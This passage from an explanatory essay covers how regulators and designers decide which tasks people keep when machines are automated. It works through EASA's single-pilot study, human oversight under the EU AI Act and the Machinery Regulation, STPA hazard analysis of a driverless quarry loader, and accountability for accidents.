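Manufacturers proposed needing fewer of those extra pilots by leaving one pilot in the cockpit during cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations. It commissioned a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study this idea and the more demanding one of flying the whole trip with a single pilot. The study, published in 2025, concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that cruising with one pilot in present-day cockpits would be as safe as flying with two.

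The researchers drew on earlier research, a hazard analysis and simulator trials. They were concerned that a lone pilot might fall ill or asleep without anyone noticing, make a mistake that a colleague would have caught, or need to go to the toilet. They also considered sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. EASA already advises pilots who nap briefly in the cockpit to allow 20 minutes to recover before taking control again, but a pilot woken because a colleague has collapsed may not have that long.

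A calculation long used in aviation medicine, the "1% rule", gives an idea of what the second pilot is worth. It starts from a pilot with a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation in a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance in any one hour is

0.01 / 8,760 ≈ 1.1 in a million

On a one-hour flight, about a tenth of the time is critical because the aircraft is near the ground. The rule assumes that the other pilot fails to recover the aircraft in one out of 100 incapacitations during that time, and always succeeds during the rest of the flight. The accident rate is then

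1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

or roughly one in a billion hours. If nobody and nothing could take over, every incapacitation would end in a crash and the rate would be a thousand times higher. An automatic landing system would have to work 999 times out of 1,000 to close the gap.

Cruising with one pilot is much less dangerous than that worst case, since the other pilot is on board and the autopilot can usually hold the aircraft steady for a while. But cruise counts as harmless in the calculation only because an alert second pilot is in the cockpit. If that pilot is asleep in a bunk, somebody has to measure how quickly the aircraft detects that the pilot flying is incapacitated, how long the sleeping pilot takes to reach the cockpit, and how well that pilot then performs.

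EASA concluded that smaller crews have not been shown to be safe enough in current cockpits. Its study did not measure how many more accidents they would cause. EASA is now studying whether better cockpit technology can make flights with two pilots safer before it considers removing one. An advantage of this order is that a monitor for drowsy or incapacitated pilots could be tested while a second pilot is still there to notice its mistakes.

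### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as an AI safety component in a gas or electricity network. Before automation, an engineer in the network's control room might have decided when to cut the pressure in a pipe. When the AI makes that decision, the engineer oversees the AI.

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to the task must be able to:

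- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

A separate article obliges the organisation using the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

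Most of this describes a person on the loop, but Article 14 puts people in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of these demands to design for. A warning in the manual may not be enough, even if a lenient inspector might accept it, because some of the drivers who hit obstacles on Victor's test track had been explicitly told about the limits of their cars. A more convincing test would be to give operators some wrong outputs and count how many they reject.

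The Act originally applied these requirements to listed uses such as energy networks from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Under the 2026 agreement, AI in machinery is covered mainly by the Machinery Regulation.

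The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, includes a requirement for autonomous mobile machines, such as a driverless loader in a quarry. The driver becomes a supervisor who watches from a distance, and not necessarily all the time. In autonomous mode, the machine must perform its essential safety functions without constant human involvement.

Where relevant, such a machine needs a "supervisory function". This must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine and its surroundings, directly or on a screen, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine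 must not run when the supervisory function is off.

A supervisor could therefore do something else while the loader works, but the loader must not operate with its link to the supervisor switched off. If the loader fails to detect a person behind a heap of gravel, the supervisor, like a Waymo agent, may have no reason to look.

### Where the rules agree and conflict

| Case | Old role | New role | Duties that remain | Status |
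|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliant reactors (US) | Individually licensed crew at the controls | Generally licensed operator | Monitor, shut down, direct staff, handle emergencies | In force since 29 April 2026 |
| Drones beyond sight (US) | Certified pilot steering one drone | Operations supervisor and, where needed, flight coordinator | Oversee safety, monitor flights, give high-level commands | Proposed; final rule unpublished on 8 December 2026 |
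| Airliners (Europe) | Two pilots | Unchanged | Fly, monitor, check each other, take over | One-pilot cruise not shown to be as safe |
| High-risk AI and autonomous machines (EU) | Decision-maker or driver | Overseer or supervisor | Notice problems, override or stop the AI; answer alerts, stop or move the machine | AI Act: December 2027 or August 2028; machinery: January 2027 |

None of these regulators treats a high level of automation as sufficient reason to drop the human role. The NRC told a commenter that the test is whether safe operation relies on the operator, however autonomous the plant is. The same test explains why the NRC drops medical examinations for operators whose collapse would not endanger the plant, while a pilot's possible collapse is one of the main reasons EASA wants a second pilot.

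The rules also keep a way for a person to stop a machine that can stop safely. Reactor operators can shut down the reactor, overseers can halt an AI system, and supervisors can stop a loader. An airliner over the ocean cannot stop safely, and it is the only one of these machines that still has the same crew as before.

Regulators disagree about how closely people should watch automated machines. The NRC's Part 53 requires continual monitoring even of a reactor that should need no human help. The Machinery Regulation accepts occasional attention to a loader, although it could crush someone. Research on vigilance supports good alerts more than constant watching, provided the machine can detect what it should report. The NRC's requirement therefore makes more sense as a way to keep somebody responsible and informed than as protection against a sudden failure.

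The rules conflict most over how much power to give the person. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system's output. Part 53 requires safety features that human mistakes cannot disable, and both the drone proposal and the Machinery Regulation limit the commands a person can give. Suppose a company uses AI to decide when the pressure vessel's relief valve should open. An operator who can override every decision could hold the valve shut by mistake, which a rule like Part 53 would not allow. But with no override at all, he could not open the valve when the AI missed a rise in pressure.

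A designer could let the operator open the valve at any time but never hold it shut above 2.6 bar. Article 14 allows this because it requires the power to override only where appropriate and proportionate. This works because opening the valve by mistake is nearly always safer than holding it shut by mistake. It would not help with a drone that must either land on a busy road or fly on with a failing battery, because neither command is reliably safe.

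## Deciding which activities people must keep

Most machines have dozens of functions, and a designer has to decide for each one whether a person should keep performing it.

For example, an AI system might drive a wheel loader in a quarry, scooping crushed rock from a stockpile and tipping it into trucks, while an operator in a control room oversees it and several other driverless machines. This is only slightly ahead of current practice. Heidelberg Materials, which makes cement and gravel, plans to test an autonomous wheel loader at a pit in northern Germany, according to Equipment World's *Self-Driving Cat, Komatsu Dump Trucks Haul 2M Tons at Heidelberg Quarry*.

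People still work near driverless loaders in mines. In *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), the NSW Resources Regulator, the mine safety regulator in New South Wales, lists inspections, repairs and road maintenance as reasons to enter an area where autonomous machines run. It also warns that automation can create new dangers as it removes old ones. For example, remote control let operators stay away from places where falling rock could bury them, but some stood too close to the machines they were controlling and were crushed. The regulator does not accept an increase in risk to workers, whatever the reason for automating.

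### Whether a division of work is feasible

A designer can start by rejecting divisions of work that could not function. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) sets out five requirements that a division must meet.

Each person and each machine must be capable of every task they are given. An operator probably cannot judge from video, for example, whether the ground will bear the loader's weight. Feigh and Pritchett think designers often judge machines too leniently, by asking only whether a machine can do the task in expected conditions. With a human colleague, designers would also ask who is responsible for the result.

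Each must also be able to do all its tasks together. Suppose the control-room operator spends 32 minutes of each hour on ten requests to enter the loader's area, at two minutes each, and four restarts, at three minutes each. If a radio mast then fails and eight machines stop, checking and restarting them takes 24 minutes, during which repair crews keep asking to come in. The operator has to leave machines idle, keep crews waiting or skip checks. Feigh and Pritchett compare this with a fire station, which needs enough staff for a fire and not just for an average day. They also want each person's tasks to form a coherent role. Restarts and entry requests fit together because both depend on knowing who is in the area.

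Dividing a task between a person and a machine creates the work of coordinating the parts, which has to be manageable too. In some cockpits the pilot controls the aircraft's pitch while an automatic throttle controls the engines, and when the throttle changes the speed, the pilot has to correct the pitch. The same problem would arise if a loader steered itself while a remote operator set its speed. It is simpler to give control of the whole movement to either the person or the machine.

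The last two requirements concern timing. The division has to suit the way the work unfolds, including interruptions and emergencies. Designers should also choose it deliberately and early, before they build equipment that is expensive to change.

These requirements rule out bad divisions of work but are not enough to choose a good one, and Feigh and Pritchett do not offer a method for choosing. Some designers doubt that a formal method helps at all. In *The Future of Function Allocation*, Hancock and Scallen (1996) recall that Robert Fuld, drawing on his own experience, had called formal function allocation a problematic and frustrating way to pursue practical design. They were more troubled that nobody in the field replied. Fuld's criticism is fair if a designer expects a procedure to produce the answer, but a procedure can still help the designer find out what could go wrong with each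 task and so see more easily who could prevent it.

### Finding the unsafe commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is such a procedure, and the unsafe reactor takeovers that Mascherona and colleagues describe are the kind of result it gives. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes it as a way to find accidents that can happen even when no part fails first. In one of the handbook's examples, the brake pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, though the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots kept pressing the pedals harder and longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to correct the software.

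The analysis has four steps, shown here for the loader.

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss in the worst surroundings. "The loader moves while a person is within its reach" is a hazard, and "the brakes fail" is only one possible cause of it.
2. Draw who commands what, and what information comes back. Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, includes operations management in this diagram as well as operators and automatic controllers. A manager's order to keep the loader running therefore belongs in it.
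3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen. The operator might restart the loader because the screen still shows where a technician was five minutes ago.

In the third step, the analyst asks the same four questions about every command. The table gives answers for two of the loader's.

| How the command could be unsafe | "Stop" | "You may enter the loader's area" |
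|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody stops the loader when a surveyor walks into its path | A crew gets no answer and goes in anyway |
| Given when it should not be | The loader stops on a slope with a truck close behind | The operator admits a crew just before blasting |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The loader brakes after reaching the surveyor | The operator admits the crew first and stops the loader second |
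| Ends too soon or lasts too long | The loader releases its brakes while the surveyor is still crossing | Permission runs out while the crew is inside |

Every entry on the list needs to include the context that makes the command unsafe, such as a truck close behind, because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas keep an entry even if a safeguard already deals with it, because the safeguard might fail.

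In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat applied STPA to a real quarry project in which driverless haulers worked alongside a loader with a human driver. To move a hauler by remote control, a worker asks the fleet computer to release it. If the computer releases a hauler that nobody has asked for, the hauler switches to remote control with no remote operator connected, possibly while it is moving. Such a release was one of 15 unsafe commands they found in a first session on a single simplified case.

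STPA examines one command at a time, so it can miss a dangerous combination of commands. For example, one operator might restart the loader just as another admits a crew, though each command would be safe on its own. In *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat therefore add a check for simultaneous commands. They report that working from the engineers' full drawings took too much effort, and that the drawings omitted some signals, such as a manager's wave of the hand. A software update can also change how a machine behaves and leave the analysis out of date.

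### Five tests for keeping a person

STPA identifies what must not happen but leaves open who should prevent it. For each task, the designer can ask five more questions:

1. Can the machine reach a safe state alone, and soon enough?
2. Can it tell when it has left its validated conditions?
3. Would a person have the time, information, skill and authority to do better?
4. Does the task need a check that does not depend on the machine?
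5. Does the choice turn on values or on legal authority?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes, the task needs no human fallback. If either is no, the answer to the third shows whether a person would help. If that answer is also no, the designer has to improve the machine or narrow the conditions in which it works, because adding a person would only look like a safeguard. Gunhild Sætren, a professor who manages the Arctic Safety Centre in Svalbard, makes a similar point in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*. She says that human control is "not just a symbolic emergency button" and requires awareness, time and a real ability to intervene.

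The answers to the fourth and fifth questions can be a reason to keep a task with a person even if the machine does it well. It is easy to overestimate how independent a person's judgement is from the machine. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a machine from people whose judgement depends on what the machine shows them. An operator who checks the loader's path on a map built from the loader's own sensors will miss anything the sensors did not detect. A camera on a mast would give the operator a separate view.

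Applied to the loader, the tests suggest this division:

| Activity | The machine | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | Detects them and brakes | Sets speed limits in advance |
| Responding to lost communication | Stops | Finds the cause |
| Restarting after a stop | Resumes after routine pauses | Authorises a restart after a fault or emergency stop |
| Giving permission to enter a shared zone | Blocks entry until the loader has stopped | Decides who goes in and confirms that they have left |
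| Isolating the loader for maintenance | Parks and lowers the bucket | Cuts off the power and locks it |
| Approving a software update | Runs tests | Accepts or refuses the update |

### Tasks that should leave the human

Obstacle avoidance should go to the machine, mainly because of time. If a vehicle moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and brakes at a rate a, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

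At 15 km/h the loader covers 4.2 metres a second. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, its software reacts in 0.3 seconds, and an operator watching a screen takes 2 seconds to react, then the loader stops in 4.1 metres under software control and 11.2 metres under the operator's control. If a surveyor steps out 10 metres ahead, the software stops the loader with almost 6 metres to spare. Under the operator's control, the loader hits the surveyor at about 10 km/h.

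The loader therefore needs what the NSW Resources Regulator calls collision avoidance technology, which acts by itself. Proximity detection only warns somebody.

The software could still overlook a surveyor crouching behind a heap of gravel, but so could an operator watching a screen. A second sensor of a different type, a lower speed near the heaps and a fence would each help more than the operator would. Anyone nearby should have a stop button, because stopping the loader is nearly always safe. However, the designer should not rely on somebody pressing it in time.

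The second test is harder for the loader to pass because it must detect when dust or rain has blocked its sensors. If it cannot, a person has to stop work before the weather gets that bad. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, gives stopping operations in bad weather as an example of a primary control.

The case for having the machine respond is even clearer when communication is lost, because the operator's commands travel over the link that has failed. The loader has to detect the loss and stop itself. If it waits one second before braking, it travels about 7 metres in total. The designer still has to decide where it may stop, since stopping on a slope with trucks coming down it is unsafe. The trucks need to be able to detect the loader without using the same link. The rule should also cover a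 machine that has lost its controller for any other reason, such as the hauler that the fleet computer released by mistake.

### Tasks that should stay

A person should authorise a restart after a fault. A stopped loader is normally safe, so waiting only reduces production. A loader that stopped because it misread its surroundings also cannot reliably check whether it is reading them correctly now, whereas a person can walk over and look. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. Its example of human control over a robot includes authorising restarts after failures.

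The operator should not have to approve every restart. The loader might pause 200 times a day to let trucks pass and stop twice because of a fault. If the operator had to approve all 202 restarts, only about one in a hundred would need any thought, and approving them would soon become a habit. The loader should resume by itself when it paused for a known reason and can detect that the reason no longer applies.

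It is harder to decide whether people should keep control of entry to the loader's area. A gate that stays locked until the loader has stopped will enforce the right order more reliably than two people on a radio. But the gate cannot detect that blasting is due, or that a contractor has brought an unlisted assistant. The operator should decide who goes in, and the lock should prevent the operator from admitting them before the loader has stopped. Each person could also take a numbered tag at the gate, and the loader could be prevented from restarting until every tag is returned. If the quarry later gives everybody a reliable electronic tag and puts its blasting schedule into the system, the machine could take over routine permissions as well.

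Isolation means cutting a machine off from its power so that nobody can start it while someone is working on it. The technician who will work under the loader's bucket should do this, using a physical lock and holding the only key. The technician has plenty of time, can test whether the loader still starts, and has the strongest reason to get it right. The lock also works when the software has the wrong mode recorded for the loader, or when control room staff have confused two machines. The technician should keep doing this even if the AI becomes much better, because a padlock costs little and protects against mistakes that nobody has thought of. The NSW Resources Regulator notes that maintenance workers face new risks when they approach remotely operated machines to find faults, so isolation should not be cut back to save effort.

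AI may well be better than any manager at finding defects in a software update, and should do much of the testing. But suppose the update halves the number of needless stops and makes the loader slightly slower to brake for people. Someone with authority over the site has to decide, after consulting the workers, whether the gain in production justifies the added risk to them. A manager who receives only a version number and an "approve" button doesn't have enough information to make that decision. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum expects the companies that build a system to tell the mine about the remaining risks, and expects the mine to include this information in its own safety plan.

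### Who answers for an accident

Some people would keep a person in charge of the loader even if that person could not make it safer. They argue that if the loader kills someone, somebody must be held accountable, and a machine cannot be.

The person in charge may be unable to prevent an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an accident despite having had little control over the machine. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

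Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the tank the operators used to judge it stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

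Certification rules can have the same effect. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot fails because the situation is too confusing, the autopilot has still met its standard, and only the pilot is left to blame.

The Uber crash in Tempe is a less clear case. Within days, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had some control, since an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian in time to start responding. But she alone faced criminal punishment, even though Uber had removed the second operator and switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking.

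Sometimes the manufacturer takes the blame instead of the operator, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. In the 1980s it gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly, and investigators traced the fault to the software. Elish thinks the timing of the news mattered, because the public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first one, when inquiries had already established the cause.

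A designer can check for a moral crumple zone in advance by asking whether a competent, attentive person in the operator's position could prevent the accident. An operator who has to stop the loader within 10 metres could not. Giving the operator that duty would make them take the blame for the accident without protecting the surveyor.

The demand for accountability is reasonable, and Elish accepts that people have to answer for what machines do. But accountability does not require someone to be watching at the time. A plant's owner is answerable if a relief valve rusts shut, even though nobody stands beside it. In New South Wales, the law places the primary duty of care on the business. A quarry company can compensate a victim's family, pay a fine, change its practices or stop using the loader, while a control-room operator can do almost none of these things.

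A serious objection is that responsibility can disappear inside an organisation. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this "the problem of many hands". So many programmers, managers and executives contributed that no one person seems to have caused the harm. The company can reduce this problem by recording who set the speed limit, who approved the update and what they knew. Those people had days to decide and could have refused, so blaming them is fairer than blaming someone who had two seconds. A named manager can still become a crumple zone if head office would have overruled any refusal. Accountability is therefore a good reason to have a person approve updates, but not to make a person responsible for avoiding obstacles.

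### Where specialists disagree

Some specialists would reject this division because it leaves the operator with too little to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* cites Hoc, Young and Blosseville (2009) among those who want people to keep a general picture of the whole operation, with no task fully automated. In the quarry, an operator might drive the loader by remote control for part of each shift. This would keep the operator's skills fresh, and in Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's 1996 experiment, a short period of manual work helped people notice later failures. But unless the loader's automatic braking stayed on, safety during those periods would depend more on the operator, who reacts more slowly than the automation.

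In Ocean Autonomy's article, Stig Ole Johnsen, a scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, argues, like Bainbridge, that people matter more as automation improves. The article's example is US Airways Flight 1549, whose pilots landed safely on the Hudson River in 2009 after a bird strike knocked out both engines. Their success depended on training and cockpit design as well as skill. The example is a strong argument for keeping capable pilots, but a weaker one for keeping capable loader operators, because a loader can wait, while an aircraft without engines must come down within minutes.

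Other designers want no human fallback. Elish recounts that Google's driverless-car programme, later Waymo, gave up on cars that hand over to the driver in difficult situations because it decided it could not reasonably solve the handover problem. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a scale from the European aviation regulator whose top category is an AI that runs everything and that no person can interrupt. The paper predicts, however, that AI in aviation will work with people for some time.

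People can still make some decisions after the fallback is removed, as Waymo's remote agents do. The loader does not need someone ready to take the wheel, but forbidding anyone to stop it would remove a protection that is easy to provide, for no obvious gain.

Much of this disagreement comes from people thinking about different machines. Those who want active operators tend to write about aircraft and ships, which often cannot stop, while Google was designing a car that usually can. The loader example doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because its operator still has to judge whether a restart is safe and may judge badly after months away from the rock face. An hour of remote driving each week might improve that judgement, or regular walks around the site might improve it more. A quarry could compare the two by giving operators staged restart requests, some with a technician still behind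 the loader.
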